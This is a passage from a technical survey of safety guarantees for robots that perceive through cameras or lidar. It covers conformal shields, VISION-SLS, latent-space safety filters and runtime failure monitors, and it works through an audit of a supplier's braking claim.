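*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to obtain a set of possible states instead of a margin around one estimate. It models the agent as having finitely many states and actions. A shield, which is a filter for such systems, restricts the available actions according to the estimated states. If the set for the vehicle at the wall contained both 2 m and 3 m, a cautious shield would allow only speeds that are safe at 2 m. A set of states suits ambiguous images because it can contain two places that look alike without everything between them. The paper illustrates the approach with an experimental system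 that uses neural networks to guide aircraft along taxiways. The approach is harder to apply to a fast-moving robot, because representing its position and speed with finitely many states would require a fine grid.

### Certificates written on lidar data

*Learning Safe, Generalizable Perception-based Hybrid Control with Certificates* (Dawson, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2022) avoids the perception map by using a barrier function that takes a lidar scan as its input. The scan consists of the points, relative to the robot, where the laser beams hit an obstacle. Since the function does not refer to places on a map of the environment, it can still apply when someone moves the obstacles.

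To test an input, the controller predicts the next scan by calculating how the input would move and turn the robot, then applying the opposite motion to every point in the current scan. This requires no state estimate for a robot whose motion depends only on the commanded speed and turning rate. A neural network then evaluates the barrier function on the predicted scan. A second function guides the robot towards its goal. When the two functions conflict, the robot explores the edge of the obstacle until it finds a way round.

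In 500 random simulated environments, the new controller had no collisions and reached the goal within ten seconds in 93.2% of runs. A model predictive controller was safe in 99.6% of runs and reached the goal in 90.4%. The difference of two collisions is too small to show that the new controller is safer, but the new controller took only 18 ms to compute each step, against 102 ms. On a real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, it also avoided an obstacle that someone threw into the robot's path.

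The proof assumes a valid barrier function and correct predictions of the next scan, and it does not model sensor noise. Dawson and colleagues checked the barrier condition at 100,000 random states and found an input that satisfied it at each one. At 95% confidence, at most about 0.003% of states drawn the same way violate the condition, but they acknowledge that this check is not a formal proof. The predicted scan can also be wrong, because an obstacle hidden behind another one appears only after the robot moves.

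The method also assumes that no obstacle has parts thinner than the gap between neighbouring beams. The TurtleBot used 32 measurements per turn, which leaves a gap of about 20 cm at a distance of 1 m, wide enough to miss a chair leg. Anyone who adopts the method should compare the gap at the robot's braking distance with the thinnest obstacle in the building.

The approach suits lidar better than cameras because it replaces a bound on the error in the state estimate with a bound on the error in the predicted scan, and a lidar scan mostly follows from geometry.

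### When the lighting, the weather or the scene changes

Dean and colleagues assume in their theorem that the perception error depends only on the state, but on a real road the same position produces different images at noon and at dusk. A slope measured at noon therefore doesn't bound the error at dusk, even if the vehicle never leaves its training path. In both of their CARLA studies, the test images came from the same surroundings as the training images, and neither paper describes a test in different weather or lighting. Dawson and colleagues changed the scene, but they used lidar, which supplies its own light, so their results don't show how a camera-based system would handle a change in lighting.

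Dean and colleagues suggest that their results extend to changes in appearance if these change the perception map's output by a bounded amount, which is then added to R₀. In the example with S = 0.5 and a gain of 1.2, an extra error of 0.1 raises R₀ to 0.15 and lowers the limit to 1.23. The condition still holds, but the possible deviation rises from 0.65 to 0.95. If the extra error is 0.12, the condition fails.

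Treating lighting and rain as further variables gives a tighter bound but requires a larger grid of samples, and the scene itself has too many variables for a grid. For this case, the 2024 survey describes a method that treats each environment as a random draw from a distribution and uses conformal prediction to adjust the perception system. If the engineer does one run in each environment and records its largest error, each environment supplies one calibration point. A bound that holds in the next environment with 90% probability then needs at least nine environments, and a 99% bound needs at least 99, however many images each run contains. The bound applies only to environments from the same distribution, so calibrating in 99 offices gives no bound for a warehouse.

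## Building a safe controller that works from images

A camera-based controller has to combine a model of the machine, a feedback rule and an allowance for the camera's errors. VISION-SLS, which Leeman and colleagues presented at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in 2026, keeps a physical model and bounds the error the camera adds. Latent safety filters, proposed in 2025, learn to predict how image features change when the robot acts, without using a physical state. They block actions that are predicted to lead to a failure.

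An engineer who keeps the physical model can specify a clearance in metres, measure each error separately, and prove that the robot will keep that clearance if every error bound holds. A latent safety filter has no such proof, but it can guard against hazards such as spills, whose state or equations hardly anyone could write down.

### From an image to a few measurements

VISION-SLS passes each image through DINOv2, a large neural network trained on unlabelled images to produce general-purpose features. A smaller network then turns these features into a short list of numbers, three for a simulated car. Training fits this network and a matrix C together so that the network's output for an image taken in state x is close to Cx.

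On its own, this aim has a useless solution in which C is zero and the network outputs zero for every image. The training objective to be minimised is therefore

mismatch − λσ,

where λ is a positive weight and σ measures observability. To compute σ, the training program simulates a short run with the known dynamics and finds the smallest change in the sequence of measurements that a unit change in the starting state can cause. For the vehicle at the wall, two distance measurements 0.1 s apart give σ = 0.07, counting a metre and a metre per second as equal. The value is small because a higher speed and a slightly larger starting distance nearly cancel out in the two readings. Two speed measurements, as from the wheel encoder considered earlier, give σ = 0.

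The car's state is its two position coordinates, heading and speed. In the trained matrix, the column for speed contains only zeros, so the controller must infer speed from the model and a sequence of images. For a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, the columns for velocities and rotation rates are zero too.

The matrix also gives the measurement error a physical meaning, which ordinary features lack. The car's matrix is almost exactly a rotation. If each measurement may be off by up to 0.05, inverting the matrix shows that a single image gives each position coordinate to within 8 cm and the heading to within 0.08 radians. The matrix for the real robot in the hardware test is less favourable, and the same error allows one position coordinate estimated from a single image to be off by 33 cm. An error bound of 0.05 therefore does not mean 5 cm, although the controller's tube can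 be narrower than these single-image figures because it combines many images.

### An error bound that depends on position

The next step is to bound the mismatch between the network's output and Cx. Leeman and colleagues measure this mismatch on labelled images and fit a polynomial ε(x) to lie above the measured values but as low as possible. For the car, the polynomial depends on the two position coordinates. The fit penalizes values above the polynomial but does not rule them out, so ε(x) may fail to bound the mismatch even on some of the calibration data.

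They then tested the car's bound at 500 random states:

| Calibration points | Share of errors within the bound |
|---|---|
| 50 | 91.4% |
| 100 | 92.2% |
| 250 | 97.4% |
| 500 | 99% |
| 1,500 | 99% |

Fifty labelled images are easy to obtain, and Leeman and colleagues point out that moving to a similar environment requires only recalibration, not retraining. However, the safety theorem requires a bound that covers every error. If errors exceeded the bound on 1% of images, independently of each other, about 26% of 30-step runs would contain at least one such image. Increasing the data from 500 to 1,500 points did not help, so the remaining misses probably come from the shape of the polynomial and the tolerated outliers.

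### Planning a path along which the robot sees better

The controller's input is a planned input plus linear corrections based on the measurements so far. VISION-SLS linearises the dynamics around the planned path and uses system level synthesis to choose how strongly each disturbance and each perception error may affect later states. With one state variable, the safety margin that the planner needs at step k is

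Σ [ |Φ_w(k, j)| W + |Φ_e(k, j)| ε(x̄_j) ], summed over the earlier steps j.

W is the largest disturbance, Φ_w and Φ_e are the chosen responses, and x̄_j is the planned state at step j. Because ε depends on x̄_j, changing the path changes the margin. The optimiser adjusts the path and the responses together and penalises wide tubes, so the planned path may detour through places where the camera works well.

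Suppose a doorway leaves 15 cm on each side of a robot, and the robot needs a margin there of 5 cm for disturbances plus 1.2 times the perception error on the way to the door. If it takes a short, dim corridor where the error is 10 cm, the margin is 17 cm and it can't pass safely. If it takes a longer, well-lit corridor where the error is 4 cm, the margin is 9.8 cm and it can. A certainty-equivalent planner would choose the short corridor, because it computes the margin only after choosing the path.

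The standard light-dark test problem isolates this effect. The perception error is 0.02(p − 2)², where p is the robot's horizontal position. The robot starts at p = 0, where the error is 0.08, and has to finish within 0.15 of a target also at p = 0. VISION-SLS sends it towards p = 2, where the error is zero, and back. This lowers the penalty on the tube's width from 832 to 660.

The solver repeatedly linearises the problem around the current path, improves the path, computes the feedback and estimation gains, and updates the margins. Leeman and colleagues describe the coupling between these steps as a heuristic without a guarantee of optimality, so the robot may miss a better detour. For the car, the solver took 3.6 seconds to compute a 4.5-second plan, which is too slow to replan when an obstacle suddenly appears.

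### How well VISION-SLS performed

Leeman and colleagues ran each simulated task from 15 starting states, 50 times each. They compared VISION-SLS with the certainty-equivalent controller and with a planner that seeks information but leaves no safety margins. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the share of runs that violated a constraint:

| Task | VISION-SLS | Certainty equivalence | No margins |
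|---|---|---|---|
| Light-dark | 100%, 0% | 90.1%, 9.9% | 87.7%, 12.3% |
| Car with overhead camera | 98.5%, 1.6% | 93.5%, 6.5% | 48.1%, 55.9% |
| Quadrotor with onboard camera | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 29.5%, 92.8% |
| Humanoid without camera | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 2%, 98% |

A run counts as a success if it reaches the target region without a collision. A successful run can still break another limit, such as the speed limit, so some pairs add up to more than 100%.

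The car had to cross a parking lot with a nearly opaque patch blocking part of the overhead view. VISION-SLS steered around the patch and violated a constraint in 12 of 750 runs (1.6%), compared with 49 (6.5%) for certainty equivalence. A filter adapted from a 2023 method by Tong, Dawson and Fan used a network to predict the distance to the nearest obstacle. It succeeded in 65.5% of runs and violated a constraint in 27.9%.

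The theorem allows no violations, so at least one of its conditions must have failed in those 12 runs. One known gap is the linearisation error, which Leeman and colleagues left out of their program because the tubes held in practice without it. For a car at 2 m/s whose heading and speed deviate from the plan by 0.05 radians and 0.05 m/s, this error is less than a millimetre per step, while the plan allows 1 cm for disturbances. The imperfect perception bound is therefore the more likely cause.

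Seeking information helps only where the quality of perception varies between places. The quadrotor's tube cost fell only from 3,130 to 3,120, and the certainty-equivalent controller was just as successful. (The paper states in one sentence that this controller collided with obstacles, but the results table and a later sentence report success in every run.) The humanoid, which had sensors for its joint angles and body pose, performed a backflip. This shows the method can handle 59 state variables, although planning took more than three hours.

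The hardware evidence consists of three runs in which a TurtleBot 4 used onboard images to drive through an office to a point about 3.4 m away, at no more than 0.4 m/s. It stayed inside its tubes and avoided the furniture each time, but with only three runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. The team had trained the small network on 1,096 labelled images taken under varying lighting, and used a constant error bound, which covered 99.8% of the errors along the path. With a constant bound, perception counts as equally good on every route, so these runs didn't test the search for information.

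### What the theorem requires

The dynamics must be known and twice continuously differentiable, which excludes the abrupt change when a foot hits the floor. The humanoid model covered only the airborne part of the backflip. Disturbances and sensor noise must have known bounds, and the perception bound must hold everywhere in the tube. Leeman and colleagues leave learned dynamics and complete occlusion to future work.

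The designer must also know where the robot starts. For the TurtleBot, the plan allowed an initial error of 2.5 cm in each position coordinate and 0.05 radians in heading, with the robot practically at rest. The published input formula contains a correction K₀(x₀ − x̄₀), where x₀ is the true initial state and x̄₀ the planned one. A camera alone doesn't give x₀ exactly, so this term needs an external measurement. An earlier formula in the paper, for linear systems, uses only sensor measurements. Anyone adopting the method should check that the tube was computed for the formula their software runs.

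The guarantee holds only until the plan ends. The car may still be moving at up to 1 m/s when it reaches the target region, so another controller has to take over there. Stopping from 1 m/s at the car's maximum deceleration of 4 m/s² takes another 12.5 cm, and the plan must keep that distance clear.

### Filtering actions in feature space

A physical model of a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets would need the shape of the bag, the position of every sweet and the friction between them. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) avoids this by using recorded data to learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions. An encoder converts observations into features z, and a transition model predicts the next features z' from z and the action a. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and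 a classifier ℓ learns to output positive values for safe features and negative ones for failures.

Recognising a spill is not enough, because the filter has to act while the robot can still prevent it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, an established method in control theory, finds the states from which failure is unavoidable. It computes a function V that satisfies

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over a of V(x') }.

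V(x) is the lowest value that ℓ will reach if the robot always takes the best action. For the vehicle at the wall, let ℓ = d − 1, the distance left before it violates its 1 m clearance. The best action is full braking, so V is the barrier function from the first section, d − 1 − v²/4. At 3 m/s and 3 m from the wall, ℓ is 2 m but V is −0.25 m, so the vehicle hasn't violated its clearance yet but can no longer avoid doing so.

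Nakamura and colleagues solve the same equation with z in place of x and the world model in place of the dynamics. Before each action, the filter predicts z' and allows the action if V(z') exceeds a small threshold. Otherwise the robot takes the action with the highest V. Solving the equation also produces the backup controller, so the designer doesn't need a safe starting controller or recordings of recoveries. The same filter can check actions from any policy or a human operator.

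A computer can solve this equation on a grid when the state has two or three variables. The features had 544 numbers in the simulations and 98,304 on the real robot, too many for a grid, so Nakamura and colleagues approximated V by reinforcement learning. This training runs inside the world model, so it causes no further accidents, but the recorded data must already include some failures.

### Which guarantees are lost

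The filter in the first section relies on an invariant set and a margin for model error. A latent safety filter replaces the invariant set with the set where V is positive, which is invariant only if V is an exact solution for the real dynamics. Its test also subtracts no calibrated margin for errors in z'. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the world model, the classifier and V leave their implementation without formal assurances. Even a perfect solution would guarantee only that the robot does its best to avoid failure as its model represents it.

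The filter is weaker still when the world model predicts several possible outcomes, because the equation averages V over them. An action with a 90% chance of V = 1 and a 10% chance of V = −1 gets a value of 0.8 and passes, whereas a worst-case calculation would block it.

The second detail is a discount factor γ below 1, which makes the learning converge:

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z') }.

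Suppose ℓ is 1 until a failure and −1 afterwards, and failure is certain in n steps. The discounted value is then 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.95, this is positive for every n of 14 or more, so a filter with a threshold of zero would let the robot enter a state 14 steps from certain failure. A threshold of 0.3, as on the real robot, extends the warning from 13 steps to 20, or 1.3 seconds at 15 steps a second. Together, γ and the threshold should give the robot enough warning to recover.

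### Cars, blocks and a bag of sweets

The first experiment used a problem with a known exact solution, in which a simulated car moving at 1 m/s had to steer around a round obstacle. The exact controller can keep the car safe from all 250 tested starting states. The latent filter's backup controller, which used images and the car's heading, succeeded from 240. A controller trained by reinforcement learning on the true state succeeded from 246, so reinforcement learning alone accounts for some of the failures. The conditions were favourable, with one fixed obstacle and 2,000 recorded runs with random steering.

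In the second experiment, a simulated arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. It could touch and tilt them. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs in which a block fell from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. In one recorded sequence, V became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not flag the failure until step 28. An alternative filter that estimates the risk of failure let blocks fall in 22% of runs at its stricter setting, but left the task unfinished in 70%.

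A real robot arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data consisted of 1,000 runs with random actions, 150 careful lifts and 150 spills. A deliberately poor policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet, and the worst lost 24% of the bag. A good policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

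When the same team changed the scene, the filter still prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. But it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the pretrained features represented the new bags as similar to the original one, but that the transition model had learned how only one kind of bag moves. Tests that change only colours and backgrounds would miss this problem.

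### When the world model has not seen the hazard

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how a world model can fail outside its training data. They trained one on images of a car that never entered a forbidden region. For a drive into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A latent safety filter that relied on this prediction would have allowed the drive.

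Their remedy treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. Several networks predict the next features, each as a normal distribution, and the method measures how much these distributions disagree. If all of them predict the same wide spread, the outcome is merely random and the measure u is zero. If they predict narrow spreads in different places, the networks lack knowledge and u is large. The measure has to depend on the current features and the action, because the predicted features can look perfectly normal, as they did when the car jumped. The new classifier value is

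min{ ℓ(z), κ(u_max − u) },

where κ is a positive constant and u_max is the largest acceptable disagreement. Solving the reachability equation with this value makes the robot turn back before it reaches unfamiliar territory. If the data for the vehicle at the wall stop at 2 m/s, for example, the filter keeps it from accelerating much beyond that speed.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold u_max by conformal prediction on whole recorded runs. This guarantees that the filter classifies a familiar transition as familiar with at least a chosen probability. The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed hazards, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar transitions. If all the networks make the same wrong prediction, u stays small and the filter allows the action. Seo and colleagues report that the filter detected risky situations early and steered back to familiar ones in tests that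 included a real robot arm playing Jenga under human control. These results support the method but don't show that it catches every new hazard.

### When the camera cannot see the hazard

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* tests latent filters on hazards that the images don't show. One test uses a simulated robot on a hot plate. In colour images, the robot looks burnt only after it has left the plate. A filter trained on these images keeps the robot on the plate, because the damage then never appears in the images. The filter solves the reachability equation correctly, but with the wrong ℓ. A filter trained on both colour and infrared images makes the robot accelerate off the plate before the robot overheats.

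The paper checks for this problem by testing whether a classifier can tell safe from unsafe at three levels: the observation, the features after five steps of history, and predictions 16 steps ahead. A designer can run the same test by adding a more informative sensor, such as a thermal camera, to label the recordings as safe or unsafe. The first two levels show whether the robot needs a history of images or another sensor, much like the earlier comparison of networks trained on single images and on sequences. If the classifier fails only on the predictions, the fault is in the world model.

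Information can also get lost between the image and the features. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three sets of features in a task where a ball must not touch a wall or a block. The first set comes from the world model used for planning, the second from the same model with extra training on safety labels, and the third from a separate safety model. Almost every safe transition falls into the same cell of the feature space as a hazardous one with the first two sets, but fewer than half do with the third. When the filters were calibrated to miss hazards at the same rate, the one using the third set blocked about half as many safe actions as the others. Reusing the planner's features may therefore make a filter needlessly cautious.

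### Choosing a method for a task

VISION-SLS suits a car, drone or wheeled robot whose dynamics are known and whose obstacles can be described by their shape and position. A latent filter would be a poor choice for the vehicle at the wall, because it would replace the exact braking distance v²/4 with a learned approximation whose error nobody can bound. It would also be a poor choice for most tasks in which a single failure could injure someone, since a failure rate of 4 in 15 is tolerable only when the consequences are minor, such as a few sweets spilled on a table.

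Latent safety filters suit hazards that people can easily recognise in an image but can't express as limits on a state, such as spills, toppling objects and cloth. The world model needs examples of failures, so these must be practical to record or a simulator must reproduce them realistically. The sensors must also be able to detect a failure early enough to act.

Some robots face both kinds of hazard. An arm that carries an open container past a person can use a filter based on a physical model to keep its distance and a latent filter to avoid spilling. The physical-model filter should act last, on the action the latent filter passes or substitutes, so that an error in the learned features can cause a spill but not a collision.

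## Auditing a complete guarantee: a worked example

Suppose a supplier sells the vehicle from the running example with a camera and claims that, if the estimated speed is 3 m/s, the vehicle stops at least 1 m from the wall with 95% probability. A neural network estimates the distance from each image, and the software computes the speed from two images taken 0.1 s apart. Full braking begins at an estimated distance of 5.80 m. According to the data sheet, each distance reading is within 5 cm of the true value with 95% probability, which limits the speed error to 1 m/s. The brakes deliver at least 1.5 m/s², also with 95% probability.

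The supplier has miscalculated both the distance and the probability, even though 5.80 m is more than twice the 2.25 m the vehicle would need to stop without any errors.

### Six questions, in order

1. What does the controller receive at run time? List every quantity the code reads while the vehicle drives. This vehicle has only images, so the proof needs error bounds for both distance and speed.
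2. What did the team measure only in training? Labels often come from motion capture or a tape measure. Check that no run-time formula still needs such a measurement. One published formula in VISION-SLS does, at the start of each run.
3. Who supplies the starting controller? Here it is full braking, whose safe set is only as reliable as the assumed braking rate.
4. Where does each constant come from? It may follow from physics, from measurements plus an assumption, or from a guess. The 5 cm comes from errors on test images and the 1.5 m/s² from brake tests. The 1 m/s follows from the 5 cm.
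5. Over which region does each constant hold? Suppose the test images cover distances up to 6 m and the brake tests cover speeds up to 4 m/s on one floor. The guarantee then applies only where both conditions are met.
6. Does the probability apply to one step, one run or the whole deployment? The data sheet gives it for a single reading, while the claim is about a whole stop.

The order saves work. For example, if the controller turns out to read motion capture, there is no reason to examine the perception bound.

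Leeman and colleagues number their assumptions, which makes this kind of audit easier. Their 99% coverage figure for the car's perception bound comes from randomly sampled states, so it applies to a single state, not to a whole run.

An auditor asking Question 4 may also find a learned component inside the proof. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) verifies image-based controllers using a network that generates images. The auditor then has to ask how closely the generated images match those from the real camera.

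### Combining the distance errors

The supplier calculated the effect of each error separately. At 4 m/s instead of 3 m/s, the stopping distance rises from 2.25 m to 4 m. A braking rate of 1.5 m/s² adds 0.75 m, and the position error adds 0.05 m. The total is 4.80 m, and the 1 m clearance brings the braking point to 5.80 m.

However, the stopping distance is v²/(2a), where a is the braking rate. The higher speed multiplies it by 16/9 and the weaker brakes multiply it by 4/3, so the worst case is

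4²/(2 × 1.5) + 0.05 = 5.38 m.

The supplier's sum is 0.58 m too short because it leaves out the extra distance that weak brakes need at the higher speed. A vehicle that starts braking at an estimated 5.80 m could stop only 0.42 m from the wall. The speed and distance errors can easily occur together. If the older reading is 5 cm too short and the newer one 5 cm too long, the vehicle underestimates its speed by 1 m/s and also overestimates its distance from the wall.

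The corrected braking point is 6.38 m, which is outside the 6 m covered by the test images. The supplier therefore has to collect more images before using this braking point. If the brakes respond 0.1 s after the camera takes the image, the vehicle may travel another 0.4 m, and the braking point moves to 6.78 m.

The formula also shows which improvement helps most. Halving the loss of braking power, so that the brakes deliver at least 1.75 m/s², lowers the worst case from 5.38 m to 4.62 m. Halving the position error lowers it to 4.11 m, because the speed error halves too. The observer described earlier, with a speed error of up to 0.38 m/s on a wet floor, lowers it the most, to 3.86 m, and needs no new hardware. But the observer relies on the braking model, so braking weaker than 1.5 m/s² would invalidate the speed estimate as well as the stopping distance.

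### Combining the probabilities

The data sheet contains two figures of 95%, but the stop depends on three bounds: one each for the older reading, the newer reading and the brakes. Each may fail with 5% probability. If the failures never coincide, at least one occurs with 15% probability, so the data sheet supports a guarantee of only 85%. To claim 95%, the supplier would need each bound to hold with about 98.3% probability.

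A controller that relies on its estimate at every step needs the error bound to hold at every step. If the bound holds with 99% probability per step and the errors are independent, it holds throughout 100 steps (ten seconds at ten images a second) with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real errors are seldom independent. If the violations are concentrated in a few runs, 99% of runs may have none, but if they are spread evenly, every run may contain one.

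The definition of probabilistic safety in the review by Brunke and colleagues applies to each time step separately, so a controller can satisfy it at the 99% level and still violate the constraint in most runs.

Because prediction errors can be correlated in any way, the simplest option in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) is the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of all steps. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to show that the total probability of a violation grows at most linearly with time. But at 1% per step, the bound reaches 100% after 100 steps and no longer guarantees anything.

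Calibrating on whole runs usually works better. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) takes the largest estimation error in each run as one data point. With 99 calibration runs, there is at least a 95% probability that the error stays at or below the 95th smallest of these values at every sampled moment of the next run. The errors within a run may depend on each other, but the runs must be exchangeable.

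A deployment consists of many runs. If each of 20 independent runs is safe with 95% probability, all 20 are safe with only 36% probability. If the supplier uses the union bound to guarantee with 99% probability that 1,000 runs are all safe, it can allow a failure probability of only 1 in 100,000 per run. A conformal bound at that level needs at least 99,999 calibration runs.

Some recent guarantees limit how often a bound fails. ACoFi, the method in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), adjusts its threshold after every step so that, in the long run, its bound fails at no more than a chosen share of steps. This guarantee doesn't restrict where the failures occur, so they could all happen in the last metre before the wall.

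In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) prove a similar result for a robot with a learned world model. With the settings from their hardware experiment and a run of 100 steps, the permitted share of failures is 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.17 = 62%, and this limit holds with only 75% probability. They state that their method has no formal safety guarantee, so the theorem should not be cited as one.

### Why a broken bound may do no harm

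When a bound fails, the vehicle may still stop in time. The error may make the wall seem closer than it is, or it may occur far from the wall and disappear in the next image. *RTAMT* (2025), a paper on monitoring software, observes that a subsystem can fail without causing the whole system to fail, so its specification for perception tolerates brief errors. Similarly, a negative safety value in a latent safety filter does not mean failure is inevitable, because the value is only an approximation.

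The VISION-SLS car violated a constraint in 1.6% of runs. If its perception errors had been independent, they would have exceeded their bound in about 26% of runs.

A theorem guarantees nothing once one of its conditions is false, and a good safety record may only mean that the other conditions were favourable. Suppose the vehicle brakes at an estimated 6.38 m from the wall, on a dry floor and with a correct speed estimate. If the distance estimate is also correct, it stops 4.13 m from the wall. If every distance reading were 3 m too long, 60 times the stated bound, it would still stop 1.13 m away and the test would count as a success. The same error on a wet floor could cause a crash. A test team should therefore compare the measured errors with their bounds as well as count collisions.

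### The methods side by side

In this table, "not used" means that the method receives the state directly, so it does not need to read the state from an observation.

| Method | True state at run time | Starting controller | Model error bound | Invertible observation | What replaces a dropped assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing safe region (Berkenkamp and colleagues) | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not used | None dropped |
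| Return plans (Koller and colleagues) | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not used | None dropped |
| Control from past experience (Ho and Doyle) | Needed, noise allowed | Not needed | Not needed | Not used | A record of past inputs and their results; the state stays bounded but may break constraints |
| Exploring filter (Capone and colleagues) | Needed | A CBF, but no backup | Needed | Not used | Trial inputs until the filter has a valid one |
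| Measurement-robust CBF (Dean and colleagues) | Not needed | A CBF | Known dynamics | Needed for the whole state | An estimate with a known error bound |
| Robust CBF (Nanayakkara and colleagues) | Not needed | A CBF | Known dynamics | Not needed | A margin set by two gains; stating the guarantee still takes an error bound |
| Staying near the training data (Dean and colleagues) | In training only | In training only | Needed | Needed for position | A limit on how fast the perception error grows |
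| Contraction tubes (Chou and colleagues) | Not needed | A controller metric | Needed | Needed for visible variables | An observer for the other variables |
| VISION-SLS (Leeman and colleagues) | At the start only | Computed from the model | Needed | Not needed | A history of images and a perception bound that varies with position |
| Latent safety filter (Nakamura and colleagues) | Not needed | Learned | None | Not needed | A learned world model, without a proof |
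| Latent filter with disagreement check (Seo and colleagues) | Not needed | Learned | None | Not needed | The same, with unfamiliar predictions treated as failures |

Every method in the table that works without the true state and still has a safety proof relies on a physical model.

### Signs of failure at run time

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle can still act on it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that run-time assurance requires a backup and a condition for switching to it, and recommends that evaluations report delays and successful recoveries as well as false alarms. Suppose a monitor needs ten images, or one second, to raise an alarm. At 4 m/s the vehicle travels 4 m before the alarm and up to 5.33 m while braking, and it must stay at least 1 m from the wall. The monitor therefore protects it only from faults that begin when it is more than 10.3 m from the wall.

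One warning sign is that the filter or planner finds no feasible input. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), a planner for a robot that balances on a ball, relaxes its constraints with slack variables and treats any non-zero slack as a sign that the hard constraints could not be met. If the solver does not converge, the planner keeps its previous plan, which satisfied the constraints for the obstacle positions predicted at the time but becomes outdated if an obstacle moves unexpectedly. Wrong estimates may also not trigger this warning. In the slow approach with readings 0.3 m too long, the filter always had a valid input.

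The gap between predicted and received measurements can reveal model errors and sudden perception errors. But a constant perception error shifts the prediction and the next measurement equally, so the gap stays at zero. The warning can also come too late to help. On the wet floor, the gap becomes conclusive only after 0.63 s of full braking, when the vehicle can't brake any harder. The fallback therefore has to be to slow down before the braking zone and test the brakes while there is still room to stop.

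Measuring distance from the training data detects unfamiliar images or states, but it misses changes that the images do not show, such as a wet floor that looks dry. It also raises false alarms in new situations that the controller handles well. The fallback is to return to familiar states or use a backup that does not need the camera.

A monitor can also test the barrier function itself. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a function that is at least 1 outside the safe set and whose expected value must not rise from one step to the next. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. At each step it multiplies the score by 1 + λd, where d is the increase in the function over that step and λ is a non-negative number that the monitor sets from past data. If the function is valid, the probability that the score reaches 1/α during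 a run is at most α.

Suppose the function starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.02 per step, λ is 5, and α is 5%. The score then grows by 10% per step and passes the threshold of 20 after 32 steps, when the function is at 0.74. To limit the chance of any false alarm over 20 runs to 5%, the union bound requires a threshold of 400. The score takes 63 steps to reach that threshold, but the function reaches 1 at step 45, so the vehicle may leave the safe set before the alarm.

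In simulations with valid functions, the alarm rate from any starting state was at most 0.9%, against a limit of 5%. With two invalid functions, the rate exceeded the limit for about 80% of starting states. Cao and colleagues also combined the monitor with a predefined intervention on a policy that takes images and language instructions, which reduced the number of unsafe runs. The monitor does not predict collisions. A machine can move toward danger without triggering an alarm as long as the function's value changes only as its condition allows. The fallback is therefore a protective stop, and a separate check must still measure the distance to the boundary.

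### Monitors tested on robots with cameras

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor for robots that learn from demonstrations. It raises an alarm when the images have been unfamiliar for some time and the policy's proposed actions have also become uncertain. The monitor measures unfamiliarity using a network trained on familiar images to copy the output of a second, fixed network. The copy becomes inaccurate on unfamiliar images, so a large error indicates that an image is unfamiliar.

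Across three simulated tasks and two on real robots, the best version flagged 91% of failed runs and 35% of successful ones. On average, the correct alarms came 30% of the way through the permitted time. If one run in ten fails, a user who stops the robot at every alarm would interrupt 91 failing runs and 315 good ones in every 1,000.

The theorem on false alarms doesn't cover this version, because its threshold changes over time in a way the proof doesn't allow. With a threshold the theorem does cover, the monitor wrongly flagged 16% of successful runs, caught only 72% of failures, and raised its alarms later. The theorem also applies only to familiar scenes, and it limits false alarms but not missed failures. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) notes this limitation of conformal monitors and warns that raising the alarm threshold merely to reduce interventions can hide declining safety.

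Cao and Bansal compared the signals directly. Their filter measures the gap between the features the world model predicted and those inferred from the next image. It then checks the lowest safety value within a region around the new prediction, and the region grows with recent gaps. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area that made it 1.5 times as fast as in training. The gap rose at once, and their filter steered the car away from the obstacle. With Seo and colleagues' filter, the networks continued to agree with each other although they were all wrong, and the car crashed.

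Cao and Bansal replayed recorded commands on a real robot arm for throwing a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and let the filters intervene. Each of four filters handled 20 failed and 20 successful recordings under three conditions, for 480 runs in total. When the arm jerked the dustpan, the gap-based filter and the disagreement check both prevented most failures, while a filter without adaptation and ACoFi prevented few. When the images were ten steps (about 0.7 s) old, the best of the other filters rescued only half as many throws as the gap-based filter. Cao and Bansal suspect that the networks kept agreeing because the old images still looked familiar.

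The gap-based filter took about 40 ms per step, more than twice as long as the others but within the 67 ms available. It can react only after a wrong prediction, and its fallback is a learned safety policy without a guarantee. The replays don't show whether a robot can resume its task after an intervention. In a closed-loop simulation with changed conditions, the disagreement check had the fewest failures but often left the arm stuck.

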